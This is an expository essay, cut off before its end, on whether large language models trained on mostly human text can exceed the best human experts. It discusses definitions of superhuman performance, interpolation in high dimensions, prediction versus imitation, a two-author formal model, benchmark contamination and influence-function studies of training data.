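# Whether large models can become superhuman at general tasks when their training data shows little superhuman behaviour

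## The question and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people, and then adjust it to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks on a computer. Very little of that writing shows anyone outperforming the best human experts, because hardly anyone could have produced such work. Can the model nonetheless become better than those experts across a wide range of tasks, rather than at one game? The answer depends on how much the model can gain by averaging its sources, choosing among them and combining their contents in new ways.

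### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first stage of training and for a long time was by far the largest. The model receives part of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the author actually wrote, then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce this penalty. After trillions of such steps, the result is a base model, which does little except continue text. If the text is the opening of a mediocre school essay, a good base model writes an equally mediocre continuation.

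Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, divides it into supervised fine-tuning on examples of the wanted output, preference tuning against a learned judge of which answers people like better, and reinforcement learning in which a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check, scores the model's own attempts. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, report that over the past year these later stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in their use of computing power. Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning still depend on human examples and human taste, but reinforcement learning with a unit test does not depend on them in the same way, because the test can pass a program better than any the test's author could have written.

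*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect a ceiling. The training objective is to imitate the distribution of the data, so a model trained on human output might not be expected to beat the humans at what they were trying to do. Suppose 60 out of every 100 authors who answer a certain question get it right. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, so a model that imitates the text perfectly gives the right answer a probability of 0.6. If answers are drawn at random from that model, 60 per cent of them will be right, which matches the average author's accuracy but falls short of the best author's.

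Even if the training data shows little superhuman behaviour, it does not follow that the model is limited to human performance. The model learns to imitate many people, and its users can select among its possible outputs instead of sampling them at random.

### Better than whom

The meaning of "superhuman" depends on which humans a system is compared with, and writers choose very different ones. The lowest standard is the typical person. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They note that current models already exceed people in many respects but are not yet general enough.

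A much higher bar is to outperform the best individual expert. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems by percentile among adults who have the relevant skill, so a model's English prose is compared only with that of people literate and fluent in English. The 50th percentile counts as "Competent", the 90th as "Expert" and the 99th as "Exceptional". The paper reserves "Superhuman" for systems that outperform every human. It is best to use "superhuman" on its own only to mean better than the best individual expert at the task, and to name any other comparison.

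An organised group with time to work is a higher standard still. Richard Ngo, in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, grades systems by whether they beat most experts who are given time t for a task, then extends the scale to systems that beat any group of n people working together for that time. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that beats eight billion people working together for one year. Genewein and colleagues ask for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. They allow those experts only the technology of 2010, partly so that the group cannot win by building a superintelligence to solve the problem.

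The last two bars are easy to confuse. Forecasting research uses "superforecaster" for an exceptionally good individual, but *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that recent studies define superforecaster level by the pooled predictions of several experts. A model can do worse than such a pool and still beat every member of it. The distinction matters more here than in most discussions of AI progress, because training on many authors might itself pool their answers. A model that beats each of the people it learned from but only equals their combined answer is useful, though it may be doing no more than taking a vote.

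### General tasks and narrow ones

Machines have been superhuman at narrow tasks for years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), requires performance that greatly exceeds that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". He puts systems that vastly surpass people in a single domain in a separate category. Morris and colleagues' table of AI systems likewise lists AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, as superhuman at narrow tasks, and lists no system as superhuman at general tasks.

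A direct example is a training item that shows the task being done at the level in question. AlphaZero had a way to make its own direct examples, which language models mostly lack. It played against itself, searching through possible continuations at each move, and so usually chose better moves than its network would have chosen alone. The game's rules determined the winner, and the network learned to predict both the search's choices and the result. As the network improved, so did the search and the games it learned from, until late in training its data consisted of superhuman play. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) draws the general lesson that systems with well-defined objectives can surpass people through self-play, evolutionary search or simulation, without imitation.

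AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from direct examples whose structures laboratories had measured. The accuracy of those examples therefore depended on the measurements rather than on how well any scientist could guess a shape.

Drafting a contract, judging a business plan and choosing a research question have no fixed rules that determine success, and real-world results come late, if at all. Mathematics and programming lie somewhere in between, since a proof checker or test suite can verify some of what matters. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a press account of that year's International AI Safety Report, these are among the areas where the scientists saw the greatest progress, with gains coming increasingly from post-training. We would expect this pattern if checkable answers contributed to the gains, but it doesn't prove that they did.

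### What interpolation can mean

Those who doubt that language models can surpass the people who wrote their training data often say that the models "only interpolate". Interpolation has an exact geometric definition, which treats each training item as a point given by a list of d numbers. The convex hull of the training set is the set of all weighted averages of these points, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The hull of two points is a line segment, and the hull of three is a triangle. A model interpolates when a new input falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside.

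Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed how badly this definition fares when d is large. They start from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about N points drawn at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull tends to one if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if N is smaller. For 30 dimensions the threshold is about a thousand points. For 100 dimensions it is about 11 trillion. (The theorem concerns the limit, so these figures only indicate the scale.)

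Images and sentences fill only a thin, curved region of the space around them, but Balestriero and colleagues found with simulated data that this does not remove the need for exponentially many samples. Even points along a one-dimensional curve needed that many when the curve bent through every dimension. The number needed depended on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. They then used a trained network to turn each picture in ImageNet, a collection of about a million training photographs, into 512 numbers, and kept a random 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers. With 10 numbers, 90 per cent of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26 per cent with 20 numbers and 1 per cent with 30. Any point inside the full hull also lies inside each of these reduced ones, so the share with all 512 numbers cannot be higher.

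They conclude that successful networks extrapolate nearly all the time, and that a point's position relative to the hull therefore tells us almost nothing about how well a model will handle it. Even a photograph of an ordinary cat can lie outside the hull of a million others. The experiments use images, but the same geometry applies to text, which language models represent with vectors of thousands of numbers. Related work qualifies the result. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that the effect appears even when the test and training data come from the same source, because in high dimensions nearly all of a body's volume lies close to its boundary. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds that image test sets fall outside the hull, but calls the extrapolation "significant yet limited".

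So the geometric reading cannot support the claim that models are stuck inside their data. Nor can it refute the claim, because people who make it are not usually thinking of hulls. Two other readings are closer to what they mean.

The support of the training data is the set of inputs that have a non-zero chance of appearing in it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses support to separate tests whose questions could all have appeared in training from tests whose questions could not. This distinction is clear when the experimenter generates the data, but less so for text scraped from the internet, where almost any long prompt is new as an exact string but few topics are new. Support also describes only the questions, so a question that appears a thousand times is within the support even if none of the replies to it are good.

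The remaining reading is recombination, in which the parts occur in the data but the whole does not. This is the closest to ordinary usage but also the loosest. Every English sentence recombines 26 letters, so "it only recombines" is uninformative until someone specifies whether the parts are facts, methods or single steps of reasoning. Interpolation in the broad sense means producing new behaviour by averaging, selecting or recombining what the data contain. It covers all of this and, unlike the hull definition, leaves a question to investigate.

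### A corpus of lawyers and cryptographers

Abreu and colleagues mention a lawyer and a cryptographer who reason together about whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal. Suppose a model learns from text written only by lawyers and cryptographers, none of whom is both.

Averaging can produce the right answer to a question that most authors get wrong. If 40 of 100 lawyers give the right deadline for an appeal and the other 60 scatter their answers over a dozen wrong dates, the most frequent answer is still the right one. But if those 60 had all learned the same wrong date from a faulty textbook, that date would be the most frequent answer, and averaging would not remove the error.

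Selecting means following different writers on different subjects. Lawyers in the corpus sometimes comment on encryption, mostly wrongly, while cryptographers write about it constantly and mostly well. A model that follows the bulk of the writing on each subject will therefore answer like a cryptographer on encryption and like a lawyer on appeals. In an examination on both subjects, it could beat every author in the corpus without beating the best author on any single question. Zhang and colleagues use the term "transcendence" for a model outscoring all the sources of its data in this way. Readers may reasonably disagree about whether such breadth counts as superhuman ability, but no individual in this corpus has it.

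A hypothetical statute illustrates recombining. It bans the export of software "for concealing communications", and only the lawyers in the corpus discuss it. The cryptographers explain that a certain tool for authenticating messages can also hide them. Nobody in the corpus has asked whether the ban covers the tool, but answering requires only combining these two premises. One lawyer and one cryptographer could do this in a short conversation, so a model that gets the answer right has surpassed the best individual author but not necessarily a group of two.

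Some questions require information that the corpus lacks. For example, if nobody has measured whether a particular chip leaks its secret key through its power consumption, no rearrangement of the text will supply the answer. A new attack on a well-known cipher is harder to classify. Every step may be a standard textbook move, and the difficulty lies in finding the one chain of several hundred moves that works. Taken literally, the definition counts this as recombination, but it also counts most of mathematics, so being restricted to recombination is not much of a limit. In this case, the corpus lacks the search for the chain and a way to tell a good chain from a bad one.

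### Having an ability and displaying it

A model may be able to do more than it does on a test. For example, a base model that continues a poor essay poorly may well be able to write a better one, but its training rewards likely continuations rather than good ones. Part of the supposed limit on what models can learn by imitation could therefore be a limit on what they show rather than on what they can do.

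*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that models often scored no better than random guessing on three standard benchmarks, even with a highly optimised prompt. On tests of truthfulness and school mathematics, a method that used no outside labels then matched training on correct labels. Since no one had supplied the answers, the most likely explanation is that the models could already tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but the prompts had not elicited this ability. Morris and colleagues also distinguish what a model can do from what ordinary users get from it. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" but think it may be only "Competent" in practice, because most people cannot write the prompts needed for its best results.

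Elicitation means getting a model to display an ability it already has. Success shows that the ability is there, but failure may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. There is no agreed point at which further training stops eliciting an existing ability and starts adding a new one, and disputes over reinforcement learning are largely about where that point lies.

### What could count as evidence

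The ideal experiment would train a frontier model on text containing no superhuman performance, then test it on a wide range of tasks. No one has run this experiment, and it is unclear how anyone could verify that the text met this condition. The existing evidence lacks some part of that design. Formal arguments can prove that a ceiling does or does not follow from stated assumptions, but not that real corpora satisfy those assumptions. Studies of training data examine what the corpora contain. In small controlled experiments, including those that train models on deliberately limited data, the experimenter knows exactly what the model has seen, but the tasks are artificial or the models are weak.

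Studies of reinforcement learning and elicitation start with models already trained on most of the internet and examine what further training or better prompting adds. Observations of current systems involve tasks closest to the general ones at issue, but they are also the evidence for which the training data is least known. When a model outperforms every expert, it is often impossible to tell whether it interpolated, searched, or had already seen the answer.

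## Arguments over whether human data sets a ceiling

### The case for a ceiling

A model that perfectly imitates the people who wrote its training data, and whose answers are sampled at random from its predictions, is right only as often as those people are on average. Similarly, when a task has no single right answer, no examiner, however wise, could give the model's replies higher marks on average than the replies people would have written to the same prompt. If the model wrote a better essay than any person would have, that would be an error of imitation, and more training would remove it.

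Silver and Sutton (2025), both reinforcement learning researchers, reach a similar conclusion in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* by looking at what the data contain. They judge that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot" achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics. Existing text cannot contain new theorems and technologies that no one yet understands. An imitator also copies its sources' mistakes. A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, one trained 1,000 years ago through God, and one trained 300 years ago through Newton's mechanics. People replaced each of these explanations by forming hypotheses and running experiments, which a model that learns only from existing text cannot do.

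They argue that preference tuning also sets a ceiling. An expert who rates a plan before anyone has tried it cannot reward a strategy whose merits the expert fails to see. One of their examples is a cake, where a report on the taste from someone who eats it is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. They therefore propose that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions.

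Silver and Sutton also argue that the supply of useful human text is nearly exhausted. That would slow progress, but it is no reason to place the limit at human level. Their historical example leaves out part of the writing of 300 years ago, which included tables of tides, eclipses and planetary positions as well as theories. A model that learned to continue those tables would be fitting records of the world rather than anyone's beliefs about it.

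Wen, Wan and Zhang (2025) warn in *Language Games as the Pathway to Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that training a model on its own output to get past the limit of human data can end in a "data reproduction trap". They describe a loop in which a model and its users generate new text, a person or a program selects part of it, and developers retrain the model on the selection. The system is in the trap if the distribution of the selected text barely changes from each round to the next. This can happen when users press "like" mostly for safe and expected answers. Wen, Wan and Zhang propose escaping the trap by keeping the average change per round above some threshold, through conversations in which the participants' roles, the rewards and the rules keep changing.

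However, this definition measures how much the data change, not how good they are. A program that has mastered a game through self-play produces much the same games in every round, so it counts as trapped even if it plays at a superhuman level, while a model whose output keeps degrading into different kinds of nonsense does not. Many small changes in the same direction can also take a model far from where it began. Wen and colleagues have identified a real way for self-training to stall, but they give no reason why it should stall at the level of the best people.

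### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

The best-known reply to the ceiling argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), whose title refers to OpenAI's series of language models, he points out that predicting what someone writes is a different problem from writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors.

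Suppose the writer picks 83 and 97, multiplies them, and prints "8051, 83, 97", with the product first. The writer did one multiplication, but a model that has seen only "8051" must factor it to predict what follows. If it tried the primes in order, it would reach 83 on the twenty-third attempt.

Suppose the writer picks at random from the 21 two-digit primes. A model that has learned only the format of the list can do no better than give each prime a probability of 1/21, for a penalty of about 3.04 (using natural logarithms). A model that can factor 8051 gives 83 and 97 a probability of one half each, because it can't tell which the writer will put first, and its penalty is about 0.69. Once "83" is written, a single division gives 97. Training therefore favours the model that can factor, even though the writer never factored anything.

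A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method could factor the product in a practical time on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky does not expect GPTs to factor such numbers. He uses the example to show that predicting text can require more ability than writing it.

The example also shows an ambiguity in the ceiling argument. A perfect imitator's text is of human quality in the sense that people did write such text. But the person who wrote "83, 97" after "8051" already knew both primes. When writers had information that the prompt leaves out, matching their text from the prompt alone can take more skill than they or anyone else had.

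Much ordinary text records outcomes that its writer didn't have to predict, such as the results of an experiment or the day's news. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, gives the hypothetical example of doctors writing case histories of a new disease they don't understand. They can record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever without having a theory of the disease, but a model would need something like a theory to predict the fever accurately across patients. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night without finding the laws behind its motion. A model that had those laws could predict his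 next entry better than he could.

A model that only reads cannot run an experiment, but it can learn from experiments that people ran and recorded but did not understand, which answers part of Silver and Sutton's case. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that, on one theory in neuroscience, brains also learn by predicting what the senses will report next. If so, the fact that a system only predicts is a poor guide to how capable it can become.

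### From the task to the trained model

Several people who replied to Yudkowsky's post accepted that prediction has no built-in human limit but doubted that much follows from this. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compared prediction to a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a program that ignores the encrypted message and plays at random wins a third of the time, and we learn nothing interesting about that program from how hard perfect play is. The score that training reaches can be far below the best possible score.

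Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, stressed that every network has limited resources for prediction. He divided human errors into systematic and random ones. Often the simplest way to predict a systematic error is to reproduce the reasoning that led to it, which takes no more skill than the person had. Random errors are as hard to predict as lottery numbers. So Yudkowsky's observation that models must predict human mistakes gives less reason to expect superhuman ability than it seems to.

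Rarity weakens the pressure further, because the penalty is an average over all tokens. In the prime-number example, the ability to factor cuts the penalty on the first factor by about 2.35. If one token in a billion is such a factor, learning to factor lowers the average penalty by about 0.00000000235. A tiny improvement in placing commas would lower it far more. If the same list appears on many websites, the network might also memorise it instead of learning to factor. Factoring large numbers helps with almost nothing else on the internet, but rare items can still matter when one skill helps with many of them, as reasoning about causes does with medical records, accident reports and news stories.

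One commenter, Ward A, drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same fact. In a sentence such as "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya", people care whether a model can predict "Kenya", but training gives equal weight to predicting "capital" after "the". If models rival people on the few tokens people care about while giving equal weight to all the others in training, then tests built around those few tokens understate what the models have learned. This is a fair point about prediction, but it leaves open whether the extra skill is useful.

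A commenter called titotal raised that problem using chess as an example. titotal imagined a future GPT trained on every human game and no computer games. Asked for the next move in a game by Magnus Carlsen, the model would use its skill to predict Carlsen's move, and it would lose badly to the chess program Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events. He argued that if the game records name the winner before the moves, a user could get superhuman play from a good enough predictor by beginning with a statement that White wins.

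Some invented figures show how much this would help. In a certain position, 90 per cent of players with White choose move A and win half their games, while 10 per cent choose move B and win 80 per cent. Among the games that White won, the share with B is 0.08 / (0.45 + 0.08), or about 15 per cent. If the model samples its moves at random, naming White as the winner therefore raises the frequency of the better move only from 10 to 15 per cent. But a program that compared the model's probabilities with and without the winner named would choose B every time, because B becomes more likely and A less likely. This comparison still depends on how people fared after each move, so it is of little help with a move that nobody tried.

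Christiano also asked whether a model's useful skill comes from copying human reasoning or from the abilities it uses to predict humans. One test is to compare a model's direct forecast of how a news story will turn out with the forecast it reaches by predicting a person thinking the story through step by step. If the step-by-step forecast is better, part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. He thought copying would be more useful for most economically relevant tasks. He also expected AI to transform the economy well before models came near perfect prediction, so only experiments could answer the question in the meantime.

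### A model with two authors

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives a formal model for calculating when an imitator beats its sources. A question is a list of p attributes, each either +1 or −1. The true answer is a = q₁w₁ + … + q_p w_p, where the weights w are facts about the world that nobody observes directly. A person sees the true answers to a few questions and estimates the weights, starting from the assumption that each is probably close to zero. The best estimate is ŵ = Q′(QQ′)⁻¹a, where Q lists the questions and a now lists their answers. Of all the weights that fit the answers, this formula picks those with the smallest sum of squares. The person then writes down some questions and answers, and a computer applies the same formula, using only that text as data.

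A computer that learns from the writing of a single author cannot do better than that author. If the author writes down every observation, the computer arrives at the same estimates and repeats the same errors. If some observations are left out, it does worse than the author on questions the text doesn't cover.

A second author changes this. Cunningham's example has three weights, which we can take to be 5, 2 and 1 for illustration. Anna has seen the questions (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), with answers 8 and 4. She can work out by subtraction that the middle weight is 2, but she knows only that the other two add up to 6, so she guesses 3 for each. Ben has seen (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), with answers 8 and 6. He can work out that the last weight is 1, and he guesses 3.5 for each of the others. Neither has seen (1, −1, −1), for which the true answer is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. Anna answers −2 and Ben answers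 −1. A computer that has both people's questions and answers can solve for all three weights, so it answers 2.

The new question equals (1, −1, 1) + (1, 1, −1) − (1, 1, 1), and the computer's answer is the same combination of the recorded answers, 4 + 6 − 8 = 2. Cunningham calls this interpolation, but it isn't interpolation in the geometric sense, because the minus sign puts the new question outside the convex hull of the recorded questions. It isn't averaging either, since the average of Anna's and Ben's answers is −1.5 and the truth lies above both answers. So even this very simple learner can combine what two people wrote into an answer that neither could have given.

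The result depends on what Anna and Ben write about. Suppose they instead write down answers to every possible question, including guesses. Cunningham conjectures that the computer would then learn the average of their weights, which is 3.25, 2.75 and 2. It would answer −1.5 to the new question, which is worse than Ben's answer. It would also answer 2.5 to (1, −1, 1), although Anna has seen that the answer is 4. Anna and Ben know exactly as much as before, but their guesses now outweigh their observations in what they have written.

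A model can follow different writers on different subjects, which Cunningham calls specialisation. This depends on people writing mostly about what they know. On astrology, for example, the typical answer comes from an astrologer, and Cunningham reports that in October 2023 GPT-4 listed the characteristics of Virgos matter-of-factly.

How far each mechanism can take an imitator beyond humans depends on which human standard is used. Cunningham argues that averaging out random errors and following specialists can easily take an imitator past the average person, the average of everyone's answers, and the best individual over a range of questions. To beat the best person on each separate question, the imitator needs something more, such as combining observations as in Anna and Ben's case, drawing on knowledge that people use but cannot put into words, or having better priors.

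A prior is the set of assumptions that a learner brings to the data. In the calculations above, the computer had the same prior as the people. Suppose instead that the recorded positions of Venus follow a cycle that nobody has noticed. People estimate each new position from the nearest earlier ones, while a computer whose prior favours cycles fits the same records better. The model's answer would then depend on the wording of the prompt. If asked "where will Venus be on June the 16th?", it should answer using people's theory, but if given the opening of an observer's report for that date, it should continue with the true position.

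Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people because it had better priors. He does cite research going back to the 1950s, which found that simple linear regressions made better clinical judgments than experts when there were only a few cues to weigh. However, If Anyone Builds It notes that language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics, so a network's priors can also be worse than a physicist's.

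### What an imitator of many people might learn

Cunningham's computer has only one set of weights, so it has to pool what its authors wrote. A large network has room for other arrangements. It might learn something like a table of separate people, identifying the likely author from the prompt and then running a routine that imitates that author. Given an unfamiliar prompt, it would blend the people in its table, and the result would still resemble a typical human. Alternatively, it might learn one strong model of the world, together with limits for each kind of author, such as what they have never heard of and which mistakes they make. Its ordinary output would look just as human, but its underlying ability would exceed any author's, and a little further training might remove the limits.

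In an intermediate arrangement, the network could share some skills across all authors but use particular knowledge only when imitating the kind of person who would have it. It might then state a fact about rifles only when the prompt reads as if a gun enthusiast wrote it. All of these proposals are speculative, and a real network may mix them.

Storing a separate entry for each writer seems wasteful, because millions of writers use the same grammar and arithmetic, and storing these once takes far less capacity. But what the writers share might be only ordinary competence, so storing it once does not by itself make a model superhuman. Yudkowsky argued that working out exactly who is writing is harder than writing as that person would, which suggests that a good predictor does more than imitate a collection of people. Christiano agreed that "figure out who to simulate, then simulate them"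 is probably a bad description of GPTs, but he still thought that much of their ability could come from copying human ways of thinking.

Ordinary conversation with a model can't settle this, because both extremes predict human-looking text. The predictions differ once an experimenter intervenes:

| Test | Table of separate people | One strong model with learned limits |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a stored fact while the network writes as one author | Other authors' answers stay the same | Answers change for every author who knew the fact |
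| Examine the network's internal state while it writes as a mistaken author | Only the mistaken answer is present | The correct answer is present as well |
| Fine-tune briefly on answers that combine two authors' knowledge of one subject | Little changes in other subjects | Combined answers appear in other subjects too |

The fine-tuning experiment is the most direct test of the ceiling. An experimenter could write a corpus with many pairs of authors like Anna and Ben, each pair covering a different subject, then fine-tune a model trained on that corpus on combined answers for a few subjects and test it on the rest. A second model, whose corpus lacked Ben's half of the notes, should get the same fine-tuning. If it improved just as much, the fine-tuning would have taught something new instead of removing a limit. The examination of internal states is easier to misread, because a network might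 represent several authors' answers before producing one, and the correct answer could be among them even if the network had no strong common model.

### How far argument can go

Anna and Ben's notes are a counterexample to the claim that human text can never produce more than human skill, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. The lone author in the same model shows that a ceiling does exist under some conditions. Yudkowsky's argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* supports a narrower claim than the title makes. As one reviewer put it, the training objective keeps rewarding greater ability after a model reaches the human level. *If Anyone Builds It* also separates the question of what is possible in principle from whether present architectures, training methods and data are enough.

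The rest depends on quantities that nobody can derive from the training objective, including how much text records what happened rather than what someone supposed, how often people write about things they understand, and how much a rare passage changes a network of finite size. Another reviewer thought the question of a model trained only to predict human text was already "academic" by 2024, because developers had added synthetic data and human feedback. The question still matters because those later stages build on the abilities that pretraining produces, which affects what they can achieve.

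## What training data holds and how rare examples affect performance

### Text that goes beyond one person

Real corpora do contain some direct examples of superhuman performance, but each had to come from a machine, from a group or from many years of work. Such text makes up a tiny part of what people have put online, and most of it leaves out how anyone reached the result:

| Text | What puts it beyond one person | What the text shows |
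|---|---|---|
| Games between chess programs | Search through millions of positions at each move | The moves and sometimes a score for each position, but not the search |
| Chess endgame tables | Exhaustive calculation backwards from checkmate | The result only |
| Papers by large scientific collaborations | The combined work of hundreds or thousands of people | The result and an outline of the method |
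| Open-source software with public archives | Many contributors over many years | The result and much of the process, including rejected changes |
| Statutes, textbooks and other heavily edited documents | Repeated correction | Usually only the final version |
| Answers to long-standing problems | Years of search or computation | The answer, sometimes with a proof, but rarely the failed attempts |

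Examples that show only results can teach a skill if there are enough of them and they share a pattern that the network can find. In 2020, a team announced the two prime factors of RSA-250, a 250-digit number, after a computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A model can memorise the factors, which fill a few lines of text, but they leave out the computation and will hardly help it to factor any other number. Records of chess games also leave out the search behind the moves, but they are far more useful because there are millions of them and good moves have features in common. A network can learn those features from the moves alone or, as in one well-known experiment, from a chess program's scores.

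A trained reader can check every step of a published proof. But the proof leaves out the failed attempts, so training on proofs exposes a model to little of the search that led to them.

Outside games and mathematics, superhuman examples are also hard to recognise. If the training data contained a legal strategy better than any lawyer's, most lawyers would find it odd, and nothing in the data would mark it as the one to copy.

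### Looking for the answer

When a model solves a problem that few people can solve, its training data may have contained the solution. Developers usually check for this with text search. For GPT-3, OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words that appeared in both the training data and the test questions, and for GPT-4 it searched for shared strings of 50 characters. Neither search can find a reworded solution.

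In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for those reworded solutions in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. For example, one test question asks for a program that flattens a list of lists, and the training data contains a program that does this with different code and variable names. The researchers converted each test item and each piece of training text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, picked out the closest matches, and had a second language model judge whether these were duplicates.

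They searched only 1 per cent of the pretraining data, along with all the post-training data. Even so, they found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems they took from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The filters that developers normally use removed at most 6.5 per cent of the duplicate pairs. In the data for reinforcement learning there were also word-for-word copies of at least half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers had reported scores. (They have since corrected this.)

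Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, since they did not search everything and the judge missed some duplicates. The judge also wrongly labelled as duplicates up to 5.5 per cent of the non-duplicate pairs in a sample checked by hand. That rate is high when each problem has a hundred candidates and one match is enough to count the problem as duplicated, so the result depends heavily on the stronger model that rechecked every match.

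Training on duplicates of some test items can also raise scores on the test's other items. When the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Duplicates made up about 4 in every 10,000 items in the natural data, and training at that rate still raised accuracy by 10 or 11 points on the half that was not duplicated. Scores on a similar test about detective stories did not change, though Olmo 3 was close to guessing on that test anyway. A model can therefore improve greatly on one benchmark without improving at the general skill it is supposed to measure, so a high score on any single benchmark is weak evidence of superhuman performance on general tasks.

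### Looking for the method

A method is harder to search for than an answer, because a document can teach it with different numbers, in a different programming language or without naming it. The direct way to find out whether a document mattered is to delete it, train the model again and compare the two models. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the outcome without retraining:

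influence of a document on an output ≈ g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

The gradient g lists how much a small change in each of the network's weights would alter the training penalty on a given text. If the gradients for the document and the output point in similar directions, learning to predict the document also makes the output more likely. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradients change as the weights change, and its inverse corrects for the fact that training shifts some combinations of weights more easily than others. H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it.

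Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For each model they took 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. They then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

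The answers to the factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. Answers to the mathematical questions appeared there twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain documents with the result of a step, but these ranked lower. High-ranking documents tended to show how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, text or code giving the general formula appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different.

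This suggests that the models had learned procedures from many documents and applied them to new numbers, which is one form of what people call recombination. But the tasks were school mathematics and the procedures were in the data, so the study gives no reason to think that a model can find a procedure nobody wrote down. Ruis and colleagues also examined only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining data, so they could not rule out that a few rare documents outside the sample mattered more.

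Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that earlier work on pretraining data had not verified that documents with high influence scores contain what the output depends on. To test this, they trained small models with and without the sentences that support a given fact or point of grammar. They kept the cases where only the model trained with those sentences had learned it, then checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. On average, influence functions did pick them out. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences were the right kind. For facts, the share was at most 35 per cent with one corpus and 26 per cent with another. With one version of the method, two thirds of the top-ranked sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two places.

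If the method misses sentences that support a fact, it may also miss documents that contain the answer to a sum. The contrast that Ruis and colleagues found is harder to dismiss, since the same method did find answers to many factual questions. Part of that contrast could still arise because the method works better on some kinds of text than on others. Ruis and colleagues supported the method by showing that removing influential examples from fine-tuning data lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. The models that Sindlinger and colleagues trained were also much smaller.

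Retraining a model on edited data gives firmer evidence, when researchers can afford it. In the data for a late stage of Olmo-3-7B's training, 83 per cent of the machine-written reasoning examples begin with "Okay". *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes retraining the model on an edited version of this data so that "Chicken" set off reasoning instead. When the retrained model was made to begin its answer to a factorisation problem with "Chicken", it solved the problem, while the ordinary model made up a question about chicken nuggets. This shows that the data determined which word starts the reasoning, but not where the ability to reason came from.

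*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract, rule-based data before any ordinary text, and the models then learned more from language, code and mathematics. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (Humane, Cudrano and colleagues, 2025) used influence functions to choose worked solutions for fine-tuning. Within one family of models, this gave better results in mathematics than two common selection methods.

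### How often a concept has to appear

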